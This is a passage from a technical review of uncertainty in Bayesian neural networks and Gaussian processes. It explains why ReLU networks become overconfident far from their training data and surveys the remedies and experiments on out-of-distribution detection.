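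Because of this exponent, the variance depends less on density in high dimensions. For ν = 5/2, making an input ten times rarer multiplies the variance by 6.8 in one dimension. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, it multiplies the variance by only 1.015. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the effect should be less extreme for them, but a rare image can still have almost the same variance as a common one.

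Posterior variance can also differ between regions where training inputs are equally dense. Bånkestad and colleagues placed training inputs at random in a square or its higher-dimensional equivalents and used a Matérn kernel. The variance was highest at the corners and edges, although inputs are no rarer there than in the middle. An input at the edge has neighbours only on the inside, so it has fewer training inputs nearby to reduce its variance. At a corner, half of the neighbourhood is cut off along each dimension, leaving a quarter of it in two dimensions and 1/64 in six. Modifying the kernel to include mirror images of the data across the boundary removed only 7% of the excess variance in two dimensions and 28% in six. A detector based on this variance would wrongly flag ordinary inputs with extreme values.

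### From a wide network to a kernel

In a network with one hidden layer of H units, each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the activation function h. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results. Under the prior, all these weights are random and independent, so the output at any input is a sum of H independent random contributions. If the variance of the output weights shrinks in proportion to 1/H, this sum stays finite and, by the central limit theorem, becomes Gaussian as H grows. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) presents this as the intuition behind Radford Neal's result. The outputs at several inputs are jointly Gaussian for the same reason, so the infinitely wide network is a GP.

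Its kernel is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[ h(a(x)) h(a(x′)) ]

Here a(x) is the weighted sum that reaches a random hidden unit, σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, and σ_b² is the variance of the biases, the constants the network adds to each sum. The kernel is large when random hidden units respond strongly to both inputs. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives the kernel for deeper networks. Given the kernel, the variance formula gives the exact posterior variance of the infinitely wide BNN.

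The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let k₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and define an angle θ by cos θ = k₀(x, x′) / √( k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′) ). The kernel of a network with one hidden layer is then

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w² / 2π) √( k₀(x, x) k₀(x′, x′) ) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ]

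The density analogy needs a constant prior variance and a kernel whose value falls with the distance between inputs, and Henning and colleagues point out that the ReLU kernel has neither. Setting x′ = x gives a prior variance of σ_b² + σ_w² k₀(x, x)/2, which grows with the squared length of the input. In a network without biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel in a photograph multiplies its prior variance by four. The correlation between that network's outputs for two inputs depends only on the angle between the inputs, so its outputs for a dim photograph and a bright copy are perfectly correlated, however far apart the pixel values are.

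### One training input, two kernels

In one dimension, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and a weight variance of 1 has the kernel xx′/2 if the two inputs have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs. Functions drawn from this prior consist of two straight lines that meet at the origin, with independent slopes on the left and right. In the example with one training input at 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the label almost determines the slope on the right but gives no information about the slope on the left.

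| Input | RBF, before training | RBF, after | ReLU, before training | ReLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 (training input) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.98 |

At an input of 3, the RBF GP keeps 98% of its prior variance and the ReLU network keeps 2%. The ReLU network keeps that same 2% at every positive input, including the training input, so the percentage doesn't indicate how far a positive input is from the data.

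The variance itself still rises to the right, and is nine times as high at 3 as at 1. A detector that ranks inputs by variance would therefore put 3 and 10 above the training input. This ranking is correct only because the prior variance was already larger there. Differences in prior variance also produce a wrong ranking at −0.1. The training data provide no information about this input, so its variance stays at the prior level, which is only about half the variance at the training input.

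Leaving out the biases makes the example extreme. With a bias variance of 1, the ReLU network keeps about 24% of its prior variance at 3 instead of 2%, still far below the RBF GP's 98%.

A kernel can fail both conditions for the density analogy and still be useful. *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (2021) describes a GP built from polynomials, whose prior variance also grows with the input and whose kernel does not depend on distance alone. Its posterior variance is the inverse of the empirical Christoffel function, which statisticians use to estimate the support of a distribution. The straight-line model with an intercept is essentially the degree-one version, and it misses the gap at 0 between training inputs at −1 and +1. Higher-degree polynomials can follow the support more closely. The argument against the ReLU kernel therefore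 removes one reason to trust its uncertainty but doesn't prove that uncertainty useless, so experiments are needed.

### Experiments in two dimensions

D'Angelo and Henning tested several kernels on data simple enough to plot. They drew 20 training inputs from two round clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and treated the task as regression so that the GP posteriors would be exact. They compared an RBF GP with the infinitely wide versions of three kinds of network:

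- a ReLU network with two layers
- a network with cosine activations
- an RBF network, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs near a centre of its own

On a map of posterior standard deviation over the plane, the RBF GP had low values around the clusters and high values elsewhere. The cosine network gave almost the same picture. The ReLU network's uncertainty did not follow the clusters, although the network fitted the training labels well. The RBF network's uncertainty followed the clusters near the centre of the map but decreased towards the edges.

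These differences come from the kernels. The cosine kernel is the sum of a constant, an RBF term and a term that correlates each input with its mirror image through the origin. With the bias variance of 1 used here, the mirror term is at most about 14% as large as the RBF term, and it vanishes quickly with distance from the origin. The RBF network's kernel is an RBF kernel multiplied by an envelope that decays with distance from the origin, so the network's prior variance also decays. Its uncertainty is therefore low far from the origin, even before training.

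The researchers repeated the comparison with finite networks, sampling their posteriors by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with five chains of 5,000 steps and keeping 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the infinitely wide networks. This is evidence that the ReLU network's uncertainty comes from its prior rather than from infinite width or a crude approximation of the posterior. The prior on the weights matters as well as the architecture, because the network matches a GP only if the variance of the weights shrinks as the layers widen.

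A second dataset had 50 training inputs on two concentric rings, with one empty region in the centre and another between the rings. D'Angelo and Henning compared several models on it, including ReLU networks, and found that only the RBF GP and the RBF network were uncertain enough in the empty regions to detect outliers there. In a further test, they treated the two clusters as classes, and the three kinds of finite network behaved as they had in regression. They note that the density argument does not carry over directly to classification, where the posterior variance has no exact formula.

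These maps show that an exact or nearly exact posterior can be confident in empty regions, which refutes the general expectation. They are weaker evidence for RBF kernels, because the length scale of 1 suited this dataset. It was a little larger than the spread of each cluster and much smaller than the gap of about 5.7 between the cluster centres. With a length scale of 10, the GP would have been confident between the clusters too. Someone who uses an RBF kernel to detect unfamiliar inputs must already know roughly what distance makes an input unfamiliar.

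### Experiments on handwritten digits

Henning and colleagues acknowledged that their first results were limited to low-dimensional problems. D'Angelo and Henning later added a test on SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST images of handwritten digits into five tasks, each to tell two digits apart, such as 0 and 1. They again used regression, with labels of −1 and +1, and cut each training set to 1,000 images so they could compute the posteriors exactly. The OOD images were either the eight other digits or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST.

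For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. The lowest-uncertainty images found in two-dimensional slices through the space of images barely looked like digits.

Comparing the two extremes reveals that mistakes happen but not how often they happen. The average AUROC over the five tasks gives a very different impression:

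| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 1 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| Cosine network, weight variance 100 | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| ReLU network | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU network ranked clothing above digits in 99.5% of random pairs, slightly more often than the best RBF kernel. On the other digits, the differences between kernels were smaller than the variation between tasks. The kernel that fails the density analogy was therefore at least as good a detector on these images as the kernel that satisfies it, the opposite of what one would predict from the two-dimensional maps.

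The ReLU network may have succeeded on clothing largely because the images are bright, rather than because they are unfamiliar. Pictures of clothing usually contain more bright pixels than pictures of pen strokes, and a ReLU kernel gives brighter images a higher prior variance, so some of the separation could exist before training. If so, the network would do worse on dark unfamiliar images, just as it assigned low variance to the input −0.1 in the one-dimensional example.

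D'Angelo and Henning found that no length scale let the RBF kernel give low uncertainty to every test digit and high uncertainty to every OOD image. A short length scale left some test digits with high uncertainty, while a long one gave some OOD images low uncertainty. No value in between worked, because some OOD images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. The kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so shifting a digit slightly can put it far from the original. More training data would help, but the amount needed to fill the input space grows very quickly with its dimension. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a measure of distance suited to images might solve the problem.

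*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable picture of wide networks. It compares an ordinary convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, with a GP derived from infinitely wide convolutional networks. The researchers trained both on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on two other datasets. On photographs of house numbers, the ordinary network's average confidence was 0.72 and the GP's was 0.46. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, the figures were 0.81 and 0.47.

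Much of this difference also exists on familiar images, because the GP was less confident everywhere. Its accuracy and calibration error imply that its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was between 0.58 and 0.64, while the ordinary network's was at most 0.86. The GP's confidence therefore fell by at least 0.10 on CIFAR-100, compared with at most 0.05 for the ordinary network. The two drops may have been about the same on house numbers. Bayesian averaging over a wide network's prior reduced overconfidence here, and it also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 more clearly. However, confidence also reflects aleatoric uncertainty, so these figures don't show whether the posterior variance followed the training data.

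### Activation functions that restore the link

If posterior uncertainty fails to follow the data because of the ReLU activation, a different activation might fix this. A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference x − x′ between its inputs, which makes the prior variance constant. RBF and Matérn kernels are stationary and also decrease as the inputs move apart. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activation functions that imitate Matérn kernels. The resulting priors are only locally stationary, because the kernel has an envelope like that of the RBF network and the prior variance falls to zero far from the origin.

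A year later, Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed the envelope by using activation functions that repeat forever. The simplest is a sine wave. Suppose a hidden unit computes √2 sin(wx + b) and the prior on the bias b is uniform over one full period. For a given w, the average product of the unit's responses to two inputs is

E[ 2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) ] = E[ cos(w(x − x′)) − cos(w(x + x′) + 2b) ] = cos(w(x − x′))

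The second cosine averages to zero because its phase is uniformly random. If we also average over w, the kernel is the mean of cos(w(x − x′)), which depends only on the difference between the inputs and equals 1 when they are the same. A Gaussian prior on w gives the RBF kernel, and a Student-t prior, which allows more large weights, gives a Matérn kernel. Meronen and colleagues also derived versions with triangular waves and with a repeating ReLU pattern, for which the match is approximate.

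In a two-dimensional classification test using 30 hidden units and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the networks with periodic activations returned to high uncertainty outside the data, as their infinitely wide versions did. On handwritten digits rotated at test time, all the models lost accuracy at about the same rate. The ReLU network stayed overconfident, while the locally and globally stationary networks became less confident. The gain came from stationarity in general, since the locally stationary network avoided overconfidence too.

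The results on photographs were less clear. Meronen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and every model, including the ReLU network, separated familiar from unfamiliar images to some extent. The variance of the ReLU network's predictions was higher on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers, although CIFAR-100 looks more like the training data. These experiments used approximations to the posterior that need little computation, and the researchers report that such methods often misjudge the uncertainty about the biases in periodic networks. This is a serious practical problem because the derivation depends on averaging over the biases. They compensated by using many hidden units.

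Another approach is to train a BNN's prior to imitate a stationary GP. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) warns that the imitation is reliable only within the range of inputs used to train the prior. The network may be overconfident or too uncertain outside it. The paper proposes periodic activations with adjustable shapes to extend the stationary behaviour beyond that range.

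In their experiments on deep networks, Meronen and colleagues changed only the activation and the weight prior of the last hidden layer. The kernel of such a network is stationary in the features computed by the earlier layers, so its uncertainty follows distance between features rather than between images. This can help, since good features may place a shifted digit close to the original even when the two are far apart in pixel space. But it can also hide novelty, because the earlier layers of a cat and dog classifier might give an airplane nearly the same features as a cat. The last layer would then have low variance for the airplane, even with a stationary kernel and an exact posterior.

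## What do ReLU networks predict far from their training data?

Multiplying every pixel value in a photograph of a cat by 10, then 100, then 1,000 produces inputs that are no longer photographs, but a classifier can still process them, and we can work out mathematically what a ReLU network will predict. As the multiplier grows, an ordinary trained network becomes almost certain of one class. A Bayesian version usually stays below certainty, though it may still be very confident. Both can suffer from asymptotic overconfidence, meaning their confidence stays above the uniform level (50/50 for two classes) however far the input moves from the training data.

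### Why the confidence tends to one

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the basic result. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on the sign of the number it receives. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. Its scores for the classes (the logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities) are then affine functions of the input:

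f(x) = Vx + a

Here V has one row of slopes for each class. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. The boundaries are flat, which makes every region convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region lies inside it.

Now follow the ray δx as δ grows. The ray cannot leave a region and return to it later, because by convexity it would have been inside the region all along. As there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the scores for "dog" and "cat" is

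f_dog(δx) − f_cat(δx) = δ (V_dog − V_cat)·x + (a_dog − a_cat)

The first term grows in proportion to δ and the second stays fixed, so the gap tends to plus or minus infinity unless the two slopes along the ray are equal. Softmax probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the probability of one class tends to 1.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to see this. Let the score for "dog" over "cat" be

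f(x) = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) − 1

To the right of 1, both units are on and the formula simplifies to x + 1. The probability of "dog" is 0.88 at x = 1, 0.98 at 3 and 0.99998 at 10. To the left of 0, both units are off and the score stays at −1, so the confidence is 0.73 at every negative input.

The left side is an exception, which Hein and colleagues exclude by assuming that V never has two identical rows, meaning that no two classes have the same slopes in any region. They call this a very mild condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant. Under this condition, the result holds for almost every direction and covers convolutional networks, residual networks and networks with pooling layers. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help because it divides all scores by a constant, and a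 score that grows without limit still does so after the division.

Networks with radial basis functions behave in the opposite way. Their scores are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs, so all scores tend to zero far away and the probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training input is at least

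(1/γ) log( α / log(1 + Kε) )

where γ sets the narrowness of the bumps and α is the largest total difference between the bump weights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, both probabilities are between 0.45 and 0.55 at any distance above about 2.2. This network has a single fixed setting of its weights, so it becomes uncertain far away without any Bayesian averaging.

The proof needs a piecewise linear activation function, which excludes the smooth GELU function common in language models. A GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other. *Exactness at Inference* reports a regression test in which 15 GELU networks learned x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions, because each of those networks had some units that were nearly linear on the left and others that were nearly linear on the right. These networks output numbers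 rather than class probabilities, but a classifier whose scores grew in the same way would also become certain.

### What averaging over weights changes

Kristiadi and colleagues analysed ReLU classifiers that have a Gaussian distribution over their weights. They mostly obtained the Gaussian from the Laplace approximation, which takes a network trained in the usual way and replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights. The variance is therefore small in directions where a small change to the weights would spoil the fit, and stays close to the prior's in directions that the data barely constrain. The method needs no retraining, and restricting it to the last layer greatly reduces the computation.

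For two classes, let m be the mean of the score at an input and v its variance. The averaged probability is then approximately

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the probit approximation, which MacKay used to moderate his classifiers' outputs. It gives 0.5 exactly when m = 0, so it never changes which of the two classes the network predicts.

In the last region along a ray, the score is δ times a slope plus a constant. Uncertainty about the weights makes the slope uncertain, so the standard deviation of the score grows in proportion to δ, as the mean does, and their ratio approaches a constant. If the mean is 2δ and the variance is vδ², the argument of σ tends to 2 / √(πv/8) as δ grows, which gives the following confidences.

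| δ | Point estimate | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Averaging keeps the confidence away from 1, but in this example the confidence still rises along the ray. If the input at δ = 1 is a training photograph, a detector based on confidence would rate every brighter copy as more familiar than the original. The confidence always rises this way in a ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input by δ multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by δ. With biases, the confidence can fall. For example, if the mean is 3 + δ and the variance is 4δ², the confidence falls from 0.92 at δ = 1 to a limit of 0.69.

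Kristiadi and colleagues proved upper bounds on the limit. The simpler one applies when only the last layer is Gaussian. Let μ be the mean of its weights, and let λ be the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The limit is then at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

Let φ be the vector of features that the last layer receives. The mean score is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and its variance is at least λ‖φ‖², so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is at most ‖μ‖/√λ, which limits the confidence however long φ is. These inequalities hold for every input, including the training inputs. If we make the variance large enough to guarantee a confidence of at most 0.7 far from the data, even the clearest photograph of a cat in the training set cannot get more than 0.7. The bound on confidence can also be too loose to be useful. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ = 0.01, it is less than 10^-34 below 1.

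Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the bounds don't require the Gaussian to be a posterior. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction keeps the confidence below 1, even one chosen without looking at the data. The theorems therefore support spreading probability over the weights, but they don't show that Bayes' rule puts the uncertainty in the right places.

Confidence also depends on the prior variance the modeller chooses. Under the Laplace approximation, a larger prior variance lowers confidence at every input, and one near zero gives nearly the same predictions as the point estimate. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned it after training to keep confidence high on ordinary images and low on images of random noise. So some of the uncertainty in their experiments comes from tuning on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

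### Measurements on scaled noise

The two-class experiments used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets. The OOD inputs were 2,000 images of random noise with every pixel multiplied by 100. The table gives the average confidence on ordinary test images and on noise, and the AUROC for separating them.

| Dataset | Point estimate: test / noise | AUROC | Last-layer Laplace: test / noise | AUROC |
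|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.794 / 0.675 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 / 0.989 | 0.113 | 0.764 / 0.506 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | 0.994 / 0.988 | 0.505 | 0.807 / 0.512 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 / 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.667 / 0.535 | 0.936 |

On three of the datasets, the ordinary network was usually more confident about noise than about real images, as expected from the theorem. The Laplace approximation reversed this ranking. It also greatly lowered confidence on real images, and a confidence of 0.79 is probably too low for a network that tells two digits apart.

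Kristiadi and colleagues' theorems cover only two classes, so they tested the multi-class case experimentally, using noise multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer approximation reduced confidence on noise from 0.987 to 0.174 and achieved a perfect AUROC. On MNIST, the same method had a confidence of 0.999 on noise and an AUROC of only 0.096. A Laplace approximation over all layers did much better on MNIST, with a confidence of 0.556 and an AUROC of 0.973. They conclude that all the Bayesian methods performed well on far-away inputs, but the last-layer result on MNIST contradicts this.

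### Adding uncertainty that grows faster

The remaining overconfidence arises because the mean and standard deviation both grow linearly with δ, so their ratio stays fixed. If the variance grew faster than δ², the ratio would fall to zero. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU units to a trained network.

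Their construction starts with one input dimension. Place units at regular intervals from 0 outwards, so that the unit at c outputs max(0, x − c), and give each an independent random weight with mean zero. Moving outwards increases the output of every unit that is already on and also switches on new ones. When the units are packed infinitely densely, with weights scaled to match, their total variance is

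s² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s² x³ / 3

where s² sets the overall scale. A network with finitely many units eventually runs out of new ones to switch on, which is why its variance grows only as the square. The researchers added a mirror-image set of units for negative inputs and averaged the variance over all input dimensions. The result is a Gaussian process whose variance is zero at the origin and grows with the cube of the distance along any ray.

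Kristiadi and colleagues then added this random function to the trained Bayesian network. If the training data are centred on the origin and suitably rescaled, the extra variance is negligible near them, so no further training is needed. Far from the data, the argument of σ shrinks like 1/√δ. In the example with v = 1, an extra variance of 0.01δ³ gives a confidence of 0.95 at δ = 10, 0.91 at 100 and 0.72 at 1,000, with a limit of one half. They proved that the predicted class probabilities approach a uniform distribution for any number of classes, under the usual approximations for the average over weights.

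The extra uncertainty depends on an input's position relative to the origin, and the labels don't affect its shape. The modeller adds it after training as a prior assumption about distance. It has little effect in the gaps between groups of training inputs, because those gaps usually lie close to the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version has a minimal effect near the data. For ordinary OOD images, they also added infinitely many units to each hidden layer, because an image with ordinary pixel values may have unusual features.

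The table gives false positive rates in percent at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets for each training set. Lower rates are better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With extension, tuned on ordinary images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
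| With extension, tuned on noise images too | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The extension made a large difference on digits. On CIFAR-10 it had almost no effect until the researchers tuned it with noise images, which made the probabilities on ordinary images slightly less accurate. They explain that OOD images often lie close to the training images, so a single scale for each layer cannot give OOD images high variance and training images low variance.

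### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information, and the variance of the class probabilities all stop changing as one feature of the input grows. The result covers Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles (sets of separately trained networks, often treated as rough posterior samples), as well as single networks where the measure applies. It requires that none of the networks involved have a zero slope in the final region.

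The proof starts from the fact that each network's probabilities approach fixed values, usually 1 for one class and 0 for the others. All four measures are computed from these probabilities, so they approach fixed values too.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. This goes further than the theorem, because an uncertainty measure can level off at a high value as well as a low one. Suppose an ensemble has five networks, each certain of its answer. If all five choose "dog", the mutual information is zero. If three choose "dog" and two choose "cat", it is 0.97 bits, and a detector with any sensible threshold would flag the input. Detection therefore depends on whether the networks disagree. Ulmer and Cinà saw this effect when they plotted the uncertainty of several models trained on two interlocking crescents of points. Large areas of constant uncertainty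 extended beyond the data for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble, but were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

The same reasoning gives the exact limit for the Gaussian example. Far along the ray, almost every network sampled from the Gaussian gives "dog" a probability near 0 or 1, so the averaged probability of "dog" is the share of networks with a positive score. The score has a mean of 2δ and a standard deviation of δ, so that share is about 0.98, slightly above the 0.96 from the probit approximation. The mutual information rises from about 0.08 bits at δ = 1 to 0.16 bits in the limit, while the confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Moving along the ray therefore makes an input look more novel by mutual information but less novel by confidence, even though both are computed from the same distribution over weights.

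Softmax can also hide large disagreements. If one network gives "dog" a score of 10 and another gives it 1,000, both probabilities are practically 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) gives the corresponding bound. If the average probability of a class is p, its variance across networks is at most p(1 − p), so the variance approaches 0 as the average approaches 0 or 1, however widely the scores differ. In regression, the network outputs the score itself, so the same disagreement would be obvious.

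### An extra class

A classifier can also avoid this overconfidence without a distribution over weights. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The ordinary classes' scores are linear in the last hidden layer's features. The extra class's score is linear in the squares of those features, with positive weights, so it eventually overtakes the others as inputs move away from the training data.

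Suppose the highest ordinary score is 2δ and the extra class has a score of 0.01δ² − 5. At δ = 1, the extra class has a negligible probability. The two scores are equal at about δ = 202, and beyond that the extra class has the higher score. Rashid and colleagues proved that, under a condition like Hein and colleagues', the network eventually predicts the extra class along almost every ray. To detect nearby unfamiliar images as well, they trained the extra class on an auxiliary set of OOD images.

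### Networks with normalisation layers

Many modern networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalisation, which takes a layer's values for each input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 10, 20 and 30 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Rashid and colleagues note that all values after such a layer stay bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not bound these values, because at prediction time it divides by constants computed from the training data.

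Layer normalisation bounds the network's scores, so its confidence no longer converges to 1 far from the training data, but it can still be very high. If the score for "dog" levels off at 8, for example, the confidence levels off at 0.9997.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved a more general result for regression with infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. Averaged over random starting weights, the prediction of such a network equals the mean of a GP posterior whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel. For fully connected networks without layer normalisation, there is always some training set that makes the average prediction grow without limit. If the network includes layer normalisation at least once, anywhere, k(x, x) is bounded, and so is the average prediction for a given training set. The result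 also holds for nearly all popular activation functions, and for other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. These architectures can include attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input.

They tested the idea by training networks to predict a structural property of small proteins, then evaluating them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in the large proteins, compared with 31% for the same network without it. On small proteins, the figures were about 60% with layer normalisation and 58% without.

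The theorem is about average predictions, but the bounded kernel also bounds the GP's variance everywhere, because the posterior variance at x can never exceed the prior variance k(x, x). In Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis, growth in the variance limited the confidence that growth in the mean would otherwise have produced. Layer normalisation removes both kinds of growth. Whether the variance is higher far from the data than near it then depends on direction as well as distance.

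Ziomek and colleagues also show that their guarantee depends on the training method. Even in a network with layer normalisation, some of the weights that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs. Gradient descent from ordinary starting weights avoids them on average. A posterior includes every setting of the weights that the prior allows and the data support, whether or not gradient descent would find it, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to BNNs.

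### How often inputs lie that far away

Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can move indefinitely far along a ray in the space of images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Multiplying a noise image by 2,000 is a good way to test the theorem, but the result doesn't resemble anything a camera could produce. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out that text and audio are bounded too. It also argues that pictures of two-dimensional classifiers are misleading about deep networks, which have much more opportunity to extract useful features.

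The analysis applies better to tables of measurements. If a nurse enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, one feature becomes 1,000 times too large, which is the kind of change Ulmer and Cinà studied. A classifier that is nearly certain of its prediction for that patient could do harm, although a simple range check on each feature would also catch the error.

OOD benchmarks rarely involve extreme values. A picture of an airplane has the same range of pixel values as a picture of a cat. In the first set of experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, the Bayesian treatment made little difference on such inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the last-layer Laplace approximation raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964, while two approximations over all layers scored 0.955 and 0.948, slightly below the ordinary network. On noise scaled by 2,000, by contrast,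 the AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.

Unfamiliar real images can have the opposite effect to scaling an input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with different kinds of shift. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, this constant is 50/50, so the network becomes less confident without any Bayesian treatment. If 90% of the training photographs showed cats, the constant would be 90/10, and the network would be fairly confident that unfamiliar images showed cats.

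A possible explanation is that unfamiliar images produce shorter feature vectors. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10 gave shorter feature vectors to CIFAR-100 images than to CIFAR-10 test images, and that the reverse held after training on CIFAR-100. If a classifier's features behave the same way, a posterior over its last layer may be less uncertain about unfamiliar images, because the variance of the score is proportional to the squared length of the features when their direction is fixed. Suppose a familiar photograph has a mean score of 4 and a variance of 4, and an unfamiliar one has features that point in the same direction but are half as long. Its mean score is 2 and its variance is 1. The confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.84, as it should, but the variance also falls, so a detector based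 on epistemic uncertainty would rank the unfamiliar photograph as more familiar. A change in the direction of the features could offset this if the training data left the weights along the new direction uncertain.

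## Does more training data remove the uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

With enough photographs of cats and dogs, the small classifier's posterior might settle on a single labelling rule. Li and colleagues use this possibility to argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection. They reason that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over the weights collapses and epistemic uncertainty disappears, so a detector that relied on it would have to treat airplanes as familiar. But Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a problem in which no amount of training data reduces the epistemic uncertainty at an unfamiliar input. Each argument is right about its own case, and the cases differ in how much the training data can determine about the function away from the training inputs.

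### When the posterior collapses

To illustrate their argument, Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, using image features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They used a Laplace approximation to get a Gaussian distribution over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the Gaussian narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a point estimate. They conclude that Bayesian methods get worse at detection as in-distribution data accumulate, whereas a user would want them to improve.

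Averaging over the posterior has little effect on MacKay's moderated output once more data has shrunk the posterior variance. In the earlier example, a score of 4 with a posterior variance of 25 gave a probability of 0.77. If 100 times as much data cut the variance to 0.25, the probability would be 0.98, the same to two decimal places as without averaging.

However, Li and colleagues plotted confidence, which reflects aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty. Dividing the variance at every input by 100 doesn't change the order of the inputs, so a detector that ranks inputs by variance would keep the same AUROC, as in the straight-line model. The ranking disappears only in the limit, when the variance is exactly zero everywhere. The experiment is good evidence that a contracting posterior can make confidence a poor detector, but weaker evidence against ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty.

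### A label that the training data never reveal

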